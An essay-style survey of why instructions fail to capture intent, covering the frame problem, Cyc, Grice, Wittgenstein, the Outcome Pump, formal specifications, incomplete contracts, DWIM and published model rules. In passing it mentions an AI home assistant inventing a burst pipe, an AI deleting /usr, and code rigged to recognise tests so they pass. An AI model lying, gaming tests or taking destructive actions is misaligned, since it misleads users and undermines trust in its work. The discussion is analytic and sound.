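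Many AI programs take a shortcut and update only the facts that an action directly concerns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The robot updates its record of where the cup is and leaves the teapot and the room temperature alone, which is sensible. But if there was a spoon in the cup, the robot's record of where the spoon is will now be wrong. Which effects matter also depends on the job, since the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or use the cleared shelf space if it is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can set a limit in advance on what might be relevant.

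One reply is that people overlook spoons too, so a machine does not need to be perfect. Fodor accepted that people have limits but answered that this does not explain where a machine should stop looking. People usually stop in the right place. Dennett, for example, knew that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives, but he could make a midnight sandwich without thinking about that fact.

### Cyc: writing common sense down

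Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, thought someone simply had to write the missing knowledge down. In 1984 he and Mary Shepherd began work on Cyc, a database of facts so obvious that no encyclopedia prints them. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives some examples. Nobody can eat while asleep. You can usually see other people's noses, but not their hearts. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

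Lenat did not think a program could learn such facts by reading, because it would need many of them to understand what it read. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" refers to the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same, so readers must be using what they know about police and demonstrators. Lenat believed that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions. He planned to enter about a million facts by hand, after which Cyc would know enough to start learning from text in the mid-1990s. He admitted that he and Shepherd had begun with little chance of success, but they saw no alternative.

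By 1995 the team had spent 100 person-years writing about a million statements. Many of these were true only in some circumstances. For example, people can see each other's noses, but not in total darkness, and they can't see each other's hearts, except during surgery. So the team assigned each statement to one or more contexts, such as a wedding, a camping trip or a business meeting. Cyc treated a statement as true by default in its assigned contexts, and weighed the arguments for and against when statements conflicted.

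Some of the results were close to what McCarthy had hoped for. A prototype could check personnel records for violations of common sense, such as a hiring date earlier than the employee's date of birth. Lenat also described how Cyc could improve a word processor. If someone types that Huck rested his bare toes on a "warm rough wooden sock", an ordinary spelling checker finds no error, but Cyc could guess that the writer meant "dock".

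The breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting never came. Cyc grew to about 30 million statements and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, according to a history of the project that Tsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary for Cyc*. It did have practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic on a system that would find patients for clinical studies and explain why it chose them. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* reports that Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, credits it with techniques that now affect most people's lives.

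Those uses are weak evidence of general common sense, because finding patients for a study is a narrow task of the kind that expert programs already did well. Cyc also never took part in the public tests that researchers use to compare AI systems, so outsiders can't tell how much common sense it had. The project ended up with about 30 times as many statements as Lenat had thought would be enough, but Cyc still did not start learning on its own as he had hoped. This counts heavily against supplying common sense by hand, though it is much weaker evidence that machines cannot acquire it another way.

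### Dreyfus's objection and the reply from learning

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* that AI researchers misunderstood intelligence because they assumed that stored descriptions of the world guide intelligent behaviour. In his view, this assumption helped create the frame problem, as Wheeler (2008) explains in *Cognition in Context*. On Dreyfus's account, years of practice allow a person making tea to respond directly to the cup in front of her. She does not consult a list of facts about cups, so she never has to sort the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones.

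Dreyfus also argued that researchers could not solve the problem by storing facts about contexts. To know when Cyc's statement about hearts does not hold, for example, a program has to recognise that it is dealing with heart surgery, perhaps from the masks and bright lights. But a film set can have masks and bright lights too, so the program needs a wider context to interpret them, and then a wider one still. Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts". Adding more facts does not end it, because the program has to interpret those in some context too.

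Dennett thought that many of Dreyfus's complaints were about the frame problem, though Dreyfus never named it. He did not accept that it was a problem only for AI. People plainly pick out what matters, and someone still has to explain how, because saying that they do it by skill leaves most of it unexplained.

Another reply is that a machine can learn from data without anyone writing the facts down. McCarthy saw little hope of this in 1984, when someone in his audience asked whether programs might need 20 years of experience to acquire common sense. He answered that programs that learned from experience, such as Arthur Samuel's checkers player, could only adjust a few numbers, and that no setting produced some of the behaviour he wanted.

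The billions of weights in a language model can produce a far wider range of behaviour. Nobody decides which facts to include or which contexts they belong in. Language models can now work out who "they" refers to in Lenat's sentences about the demonstrators, although nobody gave them rules about police. Lenat was wrong to think a program could not learn this from the statistics of text. Dreyfus was right that nobody needed to write common sense down as a list of facts, but these models learned from text, without the years of handling cups that his account seems to require.

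A disadvantage of learning is that developers may not understand the program it produces. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes considered producing intelligence by a computer version of natural selection, and warned that a program might get out of control if its designer did not understand how it worked. Language models are trained differently, but their developers don't fully understand them either. Late in life, Lenat argued for combining learning with hand-written facts by building a common-sense system like Cyc into language models.

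If missing knowledge causes the gap, the gap should shrink as systems acquire common sense, however they acquire it. It should shrink most for mistakes that any sensible person would notice, such as deleting `/usr` or turning a gene's name into a date. Researchers can test this by giving language models everyday requests that leave something obvious unsaid. Cases like the home assistant that invented a burst pipe are harder to explain by missing knowledge, because coming up with a lie that would work takes a fair amount of common sense.

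## The view that no instruction can state everything that is wanted

People who hold the third view think that instructions always leave something out, because what a person wants depends on more details than anyone could list. For example, a builder who knows that birds fly will put a top on a bird cage even if the customer forgets to mention one. But he still has to choose the spacing of the bars, the place for the door and the kind of paint. The customer already has opinions about some of these, and will form others when she sees the cage. People who hold this view conclude that better machines cannot remove the gap between what people say and what they want, because those machines would still receive the same incomplete instructions.

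Hardly anyone disputes that instructions are incomplete. The argument is about whether something other than the words can make up the difference.

### Water in the refrigerator

Terry Winograd, a computer scientist known for an early program that followed typed English commands, came to doubt that such programs could ever understand language as people do. *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (Winograd and Flores, 1986) illustrates why with an imagined conversation. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and the other person says yes. The first person looks, sees none and asks where it is, and the other replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

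That answer is true but useless to a thirsty person. Meaningness' *purpose of meaning*, a chapter of an online book, gives some reasons to think the problem is more complicated than the second speaker choosing the wrong meaning of "water", the chemical instead of the drink. In a biochemistry lab, the same answer would be just what someone needs if she were looking for a place to store a chemical that traces of water would spoil. Two people lost in the desert might be delighted with it if they found an eggplant bush growing in a broken refrigerator. In an ordinary kitchen, a friend might say yes because there is some weak lemonade, and whether that is a good answer depends on how thirsty the person is and what she likes to drink.

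The right answer therefore depends on why the person asked. Winograd and Flores wrote that people ask questions for a reason and against a background of understanding, and that an appropriate answer has to be relevant to that background. A longer question has the same problem. If she asks for drinkable water in a container, the answer could still be a tray of ice or a baby's bottle. Winograd and Flores thought our implicit beliefs and assumptions "cannot all be made explicit".

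John McCarthy, who wanted to write common sense down in logic, especially liked Winograd and Flores's refrigerator question. He admitted that some of their book's examples were a problem for the methods AI researchers had used until then (McCarthy, 1986). He thought they called for much more elaborate versions of the logics in which a new fact can overturn an old conclusion, and perhaps for a formal treatment of contexts. He therefore saw the question as a problem for further research, while Winograd and Flores saw it as evidence of a limit.

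### How listeners get beyond the words

Pragmatics is the study of how people use the situation, earlier conversation and shared culture to work out what a speaker means by their words. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* gives an example. A friend asked to get you coffee will pour a cup from the pot or buy one. She will not bring a bag of raw beans or snatch a stranger's cup, even though you didn't rule out either. An AI agent given the same request might order a cup for delivery in three weeks.

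The philosopher H. P. Grice proposed that listeners manage this by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* summarises his cooperative principle as a rule to contribute whatever the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. Its four maxims are to be truthful, to give as much information as the other person needs, to be relevant, and to be clear. Suppose Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she replies that she has to work. She has not said no, but Alan assumes that she is answering his question and knows that she can't do both, so he concludes that she isn't going. Grice thought the same principle governs cooperation in general. For example, someone helping to build a house hands over a hammer rather than a tennis racket, and straight nails rather than bent ones.

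Critics of Grice have shown why giving a computer these four maxims would not be enough for it to work out what people leave unsaid. When someone says that some athletes smoke, she usually means that not all of them do. The standard explanation is that "all" would have been more informative, so she would have said it if it were true. But "several" would also have been more informative than "some", and nobody who says that some athletes smoke means to deny that several do. If she is answering the question "Do you know that all athletes smoke?", the same sentence means that she doesn't know. The reasoning looks convincing only to people who already know what the speaker meant. A listener can use the maxims to conclude that a speaker meant something relevant, but needs to know about the people and the situation to work out what it was.

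### The pupil who adds two

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a difficulty that applies even to instructions that seem to leave nothing out. Ginsborg's *Wittgenstein on going on* discusses the passage, in which a pupil who has learned to write out number series is told to keep adding 2. He does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says that he went on in the same way. He may have taken the order to mean "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both rules, so his earlier work cannot show which one he had learned.

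Saul Kripke sharpened the puzzle in 1982 with an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. A woman who has never dealt with a number larger than 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the same result as plus for small numbers and 5 for larger ones, so she should have answered 5. All her past sums fit this. She could reply that she learned a general rule for adding, but the sceptic can give the words of that rule an odd meaning too, and do the same to any rule she uses to explain it.

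Wittgenstein's paradox, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, is that a rule cannot settle what anyone should do, because any action can be interpreted as following it. His answer, which Long quotes, was that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people show this grasp when they actually follow a rule, so he did not conclude that rules are useless. Philosophers still disagree about what this grasp is. Some say that a person means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to give the sum, but nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime. Others treat meaning addition as a basic fact that needs no further explanation.

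Explaining an instruction adds more words, which the listener also has to understand. At some point the listener has to go on as the speaker would. People nearly always do, so the puzzle does not prove that a gap must remain. But computers sometimes go on differently. In the programming language Java, for example, a program that keeps adding 2 to a standard whole number goes from 2,147,483,646 to −2,147,483,648, because the next number is too large for the space that holds it. Java's manuals describe this behaviour, but a beginner who sees it will feel much like the pupil's teacher.

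### The outcome pump

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* considers a listener that shares nothing with the speaker. Its example is the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device containing a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the owner connects it to a coin and specifies heads, the coin comes up heads. The owner can also set odds. If the pump resets time after 99% of heads and 1% of tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

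The pump's owner is in a wheelchair, and his elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump cannot process English, so he holds up a photograph of her and sets a reset to become less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has an emergency button that makes a reset nearly certain, which is meant to rule out any future its owner would regret, but a burning beam crushes him before he can reach it.

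If he had ruled out explosions, his mother would have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. He could also rule out crumbling walls, or a rescue worker who carries out her body after the fire, but there would always be another case. A human rescuer would not need such a list, because it would never occur to her to blow up the building. The owner himself rejects the explosion because he foresees that it would kill his mother, not because it is on a list in his head. To put all such judgments into the wish, he would have to record in advance what he thinks of every possible course of events.

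He also wants far more than her survival. He wants her unhurt and not terrified, and he would rather the family dog lived, though he would accept its death to save her. Yudkowsky thinks a complete description of such preferences would be very long, though finite because a brain is finite. He writes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A listener would be safe only if it judged outcomes as the speaker does, and then the speaker would not need to tell it anything.

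In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people were citing it as evidence that he had expected machines to have great difficulty understanding human values. He wrote that he made no such claim in it and that its example is not an AI. The essay is about the complexity of human values, which he says matters for what developers would have to get a very capable AI system to want, not for what such a system could understand or predict. The essay therefore supports the claim that no short instruction is safe with every listener, but not the claim that a machine could never learn what the instruction left out.

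The pump is also an extreme case. It selects from every future that physics allows, so any omission can be fatal. A plumber considers only a few ways to stop a drip, all of which other plumbers would use, so her customer can leave a great deal unsaid. The essay gives a reason to expect that people will need to state more of what they want as a system becomes able to find more ways of reaching a goal, unless the system also comes to share their judgment.

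### Two ways to remove duplicates

Programmers can write specifications in languages much more exact than English, but they may still not escape the problem. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) starts with a request that sounds exact, to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4]. It could also remove every number that appears more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. Language models typically write the first program. It runs without errors and looks right, so a user who wanted the second may not notice.

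Lahiri's remedy is a check that a computer can run on the result. For the second meaning it has two parts:

- every number in the result appears exactly once in the original list; and
- every number that appears exactly once in the original list is in the result.

The check rejects [1, 2, 3, 4] because 2 appears twice in the original. But it accepts [4, 3, 1], although most people would probably want to keep the order. It also accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate, because neither part limits how often a number may appear in the result. A programmer could add conditions to exclude both, once she had thought of them.

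Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts every correct program, and complete if it rejects the incorrect ones. Researchers can estimate both before anyone has written the program, using a set of inputs with their correct outputs. The specification is sound on this set if it accepts every correct output. To score completeness, they replace the correct outputs with wrong ones and measure the share that the specification rejects.

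An example shows how easily experts miss an incomplete specification. GPT-4 wrote one for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required that the result contain no repeats and that:

*if* a number is in the result, *then* it is in both lists.

For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct answer [2, 3] passes. So does an empty list. It contains no numbers, so it contains none that break the rule. A program that returned an empty list every time would satisfy this specification for all possible inputs, and someone could prove mathematically that it did. Expert reviewers had nevertheless labelled the specification "strong". An automated check of its completeness found the fault, which takes one change to repair:

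a number is in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists.

The empty list now fails, because 2 is in both lists and not in the result.

Automated checks like this one need examples of correct outputs. A programmer can test a program against a specification and the specification against examples, but the examples have to come from a person who knows what the program is for. This is why Lahiri writes that the user is the only oracle for a specification. In software testing, an oracle is whatever supplies the right answer. The difficulty is older than computers that write code. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) opened a paper on proving programs correct with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how someone offering a precise definition that is supposed to match a vague intuition intends to show that the two are the same.

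A better guess can still help a great deal. In *BeSpec*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programming problems whose wording allows more than one reading. In one, a player may erase a number from a list if its position plus one does not divide it exactly, and the task is to determine whether the player can erase the whole list. The wording leaves open whether the remaining numbers move up after each erasure. With the list [1, 3], the player first erases the 1. If the 3 then moves up to first place, the player can erase it too, because 2 does not divide 3. If it stays in second place, the player cannot erase it, because 3 divides 3.

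Xu and colleagues had a language model write out its understanding of each problem as numbered requirements and predict how a correct program would behave. Their method then ran several candidate programs, compared their behaviour with the predictions, and used the differences to add missing requirements and clarify unclear ones. Depending on the model, the average success rate was 9.3% to 23.6% higher, in relative terms, than with the best of nine rival methods. Most of the remaining failures were coding errors. This counts against the strongest form of the third view, because much of what the problems left unstated could be recovered. But everyday requests, unlike these problems, often have no answer settled in advance.

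### Proofs, models and the moon

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who met to assess the threat did not believe it. The system was new, relations with the Soviet Union were not especially tense, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In fact, the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, a possibility the designers had not foreseen.

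In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith thought that a mathematical proof that the system was correct would not have prevented this. Designers begin with a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world that the system has to deal with, and they write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. It does not show that the model matches the world. If the designers' model of the sky has no moon in it, neither the specification nor the program will include one, and the proof can still succeed.

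Every model leaves things out, because a model that included everything would be useless. Some traffic lights, for instance, detect waiting vehicles by their metal, so they often miss bicycles. Smith thought that computer scientists should call proofs that a program meets its specification proofs of "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", since they show only that two descriptions agree.

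A program and its specification can agree and both be wrong. Smith's example is a program that splits a number into two factors. Its specification requires two numbers whose product is the original. The programmer tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The programmer then adds that neither factor may be 1, but the next version could answer −1 and −14.

Smith then imagined ordering a refrigerator under a contract precise enough to guarantee that the customer will be happy with whatever arrives. The contract says the refrigerator must stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use no more than 200 watts and hold half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag might meet these requirements, and so might a machine that weighs more than a ton or flings objects across the room when the door opens. The contract is also too strict, because a good refrigerator will violate it if someone unplugs the refrigerator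 or puts a working toaster inside. In Lahiri's terms, the contract is neither complete nor sound, and adding clauses to fix one fault can easily make the other worse.

Programmers can now prove things about programs far larger than the few hundred lines that were the limit in Smith's day, but his argument does not depend on size. Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, made the same point as Smith in a column quoted by egdaylight. She wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent.

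Smith was right about what a proof covers. He also claimed that there will always be another failure like the moonrise. That is a prediction about how often models fail, and it is more convincing for some tasks than others. He accepted that people can model warehouse stocks and flight paths fairly well, and that negotiations and other dealings between people are much harder to model. He still valued trying to write a proof, because it forces designers to spell out their assumptions, and they often find mistakes as they do so.

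### Incomplete contracts

People receive incomplete instructions all the time and usually manage, as Smith himself pointed out. A family might tell a soldier leaving for war to obey his commander and do his country honour, yet a court-martial can punish him if he obeys an order to murder civilians. Nobody expects the advice to cover every case, because the family relies on his judgment. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) cites repeated findings that in ordinary work, too, what workers and managers do goes beyond the task as their employers define it. Much of this skill is hard to put into words because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell".

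*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) turned these observations into the main reply to the third view. Economists call a contract complete if it settles what each side must do, and what each receives, in every possible situation. They have recognised for decades that such contracts are usually impossible to write, because the parties can't foresee everything, thinking and drafting cost money, and a court may be unable to check some of what matters. People still sign incomplete contracts every day. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

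Their example is a robot that carries boxes across a room. Its designers reward it for each box and train it in an empty room. Later someone puts a vase of water in its path. Nothing in the reward concerns vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A person doing the same job, under a contract that pays for each box and doesn't mention vases, would walk around it. She knows that a court, her employer and her neighbours would all hold her responsible for breaking it, and she would probably feel guilty too. Lawyers say that the contract has an implied term, a condition that law or custom adds to the written ones.

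Implied terms also protect her. Custom does not require her to finish the job if the employer locks her out. Both sides can predict roughly how others would fill a gap in the contract, so they can safely leave gaps. According to this argument, people could also leave gaps in their instructions to a machine if it could consult the same laws and customs.

On this view, a complete instruction is impossible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call errors in specifying rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They also think that developers cannot solve the problem by writing human norms into the machine, because norms depend so much on circumstances that this is as impossible as writing a complete contract. If the boxes the robot is carrying contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, nobody cares whether it breaks the vase. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can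 Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison with contracts to language models and likewise concludes that complete contracts are infeasible, because there are too many possible situations and complex human values are difficult to turn into rewards.

The reply disputes that incomplete instructions must leave a permanent gap. The box carrier's instructions are as incomplete as the robot's, yet she does what her employer wants, so the difference must lie in what each brings to the job. Much of the third view's problem therefore looks like the second view's, except that the knowledge needed includes law and custom as well as spoons and birds. The carrier also has a reason to act on what she knows, and a machine would need one too.

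Law and custom supply what a reasonable person would have meant, which is not always what a particular person wants. They are usually enough for simple cases, such as not breaking a vase while carrying out a task. But no custom settles whether "remove duplicates" should leave one copy or none, and a colleague given that request without context would have to guess or ask. A reasonable listener can also disappoint someone with unusual wishes. A person who orders a birdcage without saying that the bird is a penguin, for example, may have to pay for a top he doesn't need. Some of the gap between what people say and what they want would therefore remain even with a machine as sensible as the best human assistant, though it would be no larger than it is between two people.

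### Wishes that form when the result appears

Sometimes people have not fully formed a preference, so even an ideal listener could not discover it. Suppose a couple asks a decorator to paint their living room a warm white. He chooses a shade that fits the description, but that evening, by lamplight, they find it too yellow. They had no opinion about that shade under that lamp until they saw it, so he could not have learned it by asking more questions about white.

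Economists have studied a similar situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe contracts that the parties leave incomplete on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then. A complete contract based on what they knew at the start would serve them worse. The comparison is inexact because these parties are waiting for facts about the world, while the couple learned about their own taste. In both cases, though, a more detailed instruction at the start would have been a mistake or a guess.

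It is often hard to tell whether people have no preference or have one they haven't stated. Lahiri describes a user who asked TiCoder, a system that shows people examples of what a program might do, for the shared elements of two lists. She approved [2, 3] for one pair of lists but rejected [2, 2] for another pair, in which both lists contained 2 twice. Her request had not mentioned repeats. She would probably have given the same answer a day earlier if someone had asked, in which case her intent was settled and only her instruction was incomplete. It is less clear that the couple had a settled preference, because they might have accepted the yellowish white if the decorator had first shown them something worse.

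When several people are involved, there may be no single intent. Smith describes a chain that begins with the public wanting peace. The president takes this to mean a strong defence, the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and finally a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four on a wire. If a program is correct when it does what was intended, then whether this one is correct depends on whose intention counts. Smith also suggests it could be the intention that people looking back twenty years later would say there should have been.

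These cases are the best support for the claim that better machines cannot remove the gap, because the missing information does not exist when the person gives the instruction. A good result is still possible, since the decorator can paint a small patch first and the couple can look at it in the evening and choose again. As Smith observed, people learn from acting only if they can perceive what happened, revise their ideas and recover from small mistakes. Painting a test patch meets these conditions, but deleting a `/usr` directory that nobody has copied does not.

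## The view that machines can learn what people mean

People who hold the fourth view think machines can learn what people mean in the way a decorator learns a couple's taste. By the third room he paints for them, he knows they dislike yellowish whites from what they chose, what they complained about and how they answered his questions. Supporters of this view accept that instructions are incomplete, but they expect a machine to use its experience of people to fill in most of what is missing, and to ask when it cannot tell. On this view, the gap only has to become as small as it is between two people who work well together.

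### DWIM: correcting what the user typed

Around 1970 the American computer scientist Warren Teitelman was typing Lisp programs on a teletype whose keys stuck and doubled letters. This caused errors because Lisp had no functions with the misspelled names. Teitelman (2008), in *History of Interlisp*, recalled realising that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have known what he meant to type, even without knowing what the program was for. He had disliked such errors since 1960, when a compiler reported that he had misspelled DIMENSION on line 70 and then stopped. He thought that if it could identify the misspelling, it should have corrected the word and continued.

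His answer was DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". When Lisp came across an undefined name, it called DWIM instead of stopping. DWIM compared the name with a list of words that made sense at that point, such as functions the user had recently used, and allowed for common slips like doubled or swapped letters. If one word was very close, DWIM substituted it, printed a message and let the program continue. If the best match was less close, DWIM asked the user whether to make the correction. If nobody replied within a set time, it chose yes or no based on how close the match was. Users could start a program, go for coffee and come back to find it finished, with several corrections made.

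*DWIM*, in the Interlisp-D Reference Manual, gives an example in which a user defines a function to calculate factorials. She misspells two names, types 0 and 9 instead of the parentheses on the same keys, and adds an extra parenthesis. When she asks for the factorial of 3, DWIM makes five corrections, two of them after asking her, and prints 6.

Teitelman admitted that some people reviled DWIM. He had written it to fix his own typing errors, and it often mangled the errors of people who typed differently, according to the entry *DWIM* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang and folklore. Some affected users said the letters stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". *Medley Forgiveness*, part of the beginner's guide Medley for the Novice, warns that DWIM might read an unfamiliar function name, MY-FUNCTION, as a request to subtract FUNCTION from MY. Even correct guesses had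 critics. A textbook passage that Daly (2023) quotes in *DWIM reference in Lisp In Small Pieces* calls this kind of leniency dangerous because it hides errors that would otherwise be easy to detect.

The manual argues that a wrong correction does no harm, because the user would have had to deal with the error anyway and can reverse the correction with the command UNDO. The one exception it gives is a correction that starts destroying information before the user can interrupt it, which it says had not happened yet.

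The Jargon File describes a similar case at Xerox PARC, a research centre in California where Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the program that read users' commands. The editor there added a dollar sign to the end of backup files' names. To free disk space, someone typed `delete *$`, meaning every file whose name ended that way. There were none, so DWIM reported that it was interpreting the command as `delete *` and started deleting everything on the disk. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen files.

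The story may have been embellished, but the fault it describes is plausible. The user had made no mistake, and the right response was to delete nothing. DWIM changed his command because a very similar one would have found some files, without checking what the new command would do to them.

### Dijkstra's case against instructions in English

Teitelman wanted to do much more than correct spelling. In *Automated programmering* (1972), he hoped that later systems would represent the intent behind a request, so that users could be less specific. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought this would make programming harder. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), he argued that communicating more loosely with a machine can make more work for both the person and the machine. He therefore rejected the idea that the two divide a fixed amount of work, so that giving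 more to the machine always leaves less for the person.

Dijkstra's evidence came from the history of mathematics. He argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, and that real progress had to wait until people like Vieta and Descartes designed symbols for it. Schoolchildren can now use those symbols to do what once took a genius. The few rules of a formal language automatically exclude a great deal of nonsense, whereas everyday language makes it easy to produce "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in English would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use".

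They were difficult to make. Lahiri credits OpenAI's Codex, in 2021, with showing that a language model could turn English requests into valid code. Such systems have turned out to be easy to use, at least at first, and some developers now describe what they want in English and hardly look at the code. But "remove duplicates" is the sort of statement Dijkstra worried about, because it sounds clear but leaves a choice unstated. A programmer writing the code would have to make that choice, but someone who asks in English may never notice it. Formal languages are also still used, since the model translates the request into code, which the computer then runs.

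### What language models changed

DWIM's lists typically held 20 to 50 words, whereas a language model learns from a large share of what people have written. Predicting the next words of a passage often requires working out what the people in it mean. Suppose a thirsty guest in a story asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. A model that predicts the host will mention the eggplant will usually be wrong, and training will adjust its weights to make jugs and bottles more likely. Over billions of passages, such adjustments give the model much of the shared background that Winograd and Flores thought nobody could make fully explicit.

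Prediction alone does not make a model helpful, because the most likely text after a question on a web page may be another question. So developers add training based on human judgment. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model that scores answers, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model a hundred times larger that lacked this training.

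This method partly answers the third view. Nobody can list in advance everything that would make an answer bad, but people can often recognise a bad answer when they see one. The owner of the Outcome Pump did not think to rule out an exploding gas main, but he would have rejected the plan at once if the pump had shown it to him. Raters likewise don't have to put a requirement into words, or even know that they have it, as long as they mark down the answers that violate it.

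### Developers' written rules for reading instructions

Developers also write down how they want their models to interpret requests. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of the rules for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, a model could be too literal if it gives only one word to someone who asks for a word that means happy, since they may want several to choose from. It would be too liberal if it added new arguments to an essay when asked to improve the flow, because the writer probably doesn't want the content changed.

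The document also covers standards that users might not mention even if asked about their goals. A person who wants a bug fixed, for example, probably expects the program to stay in the same programming language. If the model finds other bugs, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

In another of its examples, a user asks the model to edit some code so that the tests don't fail. The model could make the code recognise the tests and return the answers needed to pass them, which would satisfy the request as worded. Unless the user has said that passing the tests is all that matters, Askell and Carlsmith want the model to infer that the user wants working code, and to tell the user if it can't find a real solution.

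OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, whose 2025 versions also told models to consider both the literal wording of an instruction and the intent behind it.

These documents can affect a model's behaviour because developers train models on them. Anthropic uses its constitution to produce training examples and rank the model's answers, as Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. Most of the constitution explains reasons instead of setting strict rules, partly because models can draw broad lessons from narrow rules. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings. A model trained to follow this rule even when doing so did not help the person might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

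A document about how to read instructions is itself an instruction and has the same weaknesses as any other. Askell and Carlsmith expect theirs to be unclear or even contradictory in places, and ask the model to follow its spirit there, which only a reader who already understood the rest could do. Whether a system will act on an instruction it understands is a separate question, and they warn that the model's behaviour may not always match the document.

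### Asking the user

Some requests, like "remove duplicates", are ambiguous even to a reader with perfect background knowledge. A model can still find out what the user means by asking.

TiCoder, the system that asked a user about the shared elements of two lists, chooses its questions by comparing programs. A language model writes several candidate programs for the same request, along with some tests, each pairing an input with a proposed output. TiCoder prefers inputs for which the candidates produce different outputs, because a question about any other input would not tell them apart. For "remove duplicates", the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] separates the two readings, while [1, 2, 3] does not, because both leave it unchanged. The user answers "Yes", "No" or "Undef", for undefined, and TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the tests she approves. If every answer halved the number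 of candidates, ten answers would pick one program out of 1,024.

Lahiri describes a controlled study in which 15 professional developers judged code written by an AI system. They judged it correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. They also reported less mental effort with TiCoder, and most preferred using it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, so it is weak evidence about large projects. But the difference is large and concerns the gulf of evaluation, since a worked example is much easier to check than a program.

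The method depends on the model writing candidate programs that differ. If every candidate keeps one copy of each repeated number, nothing prompts TiCoder to ask the user whether she wanted all copies removed.

### When a question is worth its cost

Questions take time and try people's patience, so a machine should not ask about everything. It should ask if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that it has misread the request, *L* is the loss if it acts on the misreading, and *c* is the cost of the question. Suppose the chance of a misreading is 5% and an interruption costs the user $2. With $2,000 at stake, acting without asking loses $100 on average, so the machine should ask. With $10 at stake the average loss is 50 cents, so it should go ahead. The two choices are equally good at $40. The rule assumes that the user's answer settles the matter. If it might not, the question is worth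 less.

DWIM estimated *p* from the spelling and almost entirely ignored *L*. This worked well for misspelled function names, since the user could easily reverse a wrong correction. With `delete *`, the user could lose every file on the disk, so even a small chance of error justified asking first. A good undo command reduces *L*, so a machine can guess more often. Teitelman's system recorded enough about each change to reverse it later, even if the user had made other changes since.

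Askell and Carlsmith strike a similar balance without calculating it. They want the model to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they also say that asking more than necessary on simple tasks makes it annoying.

The rule is only as good as the machine's estimate of *p*. If the real chance of a misreading is 5% but the machine estimates 0.05%, it will calculate an average loss of $1 on the $2,000 task and go ahead without asking.

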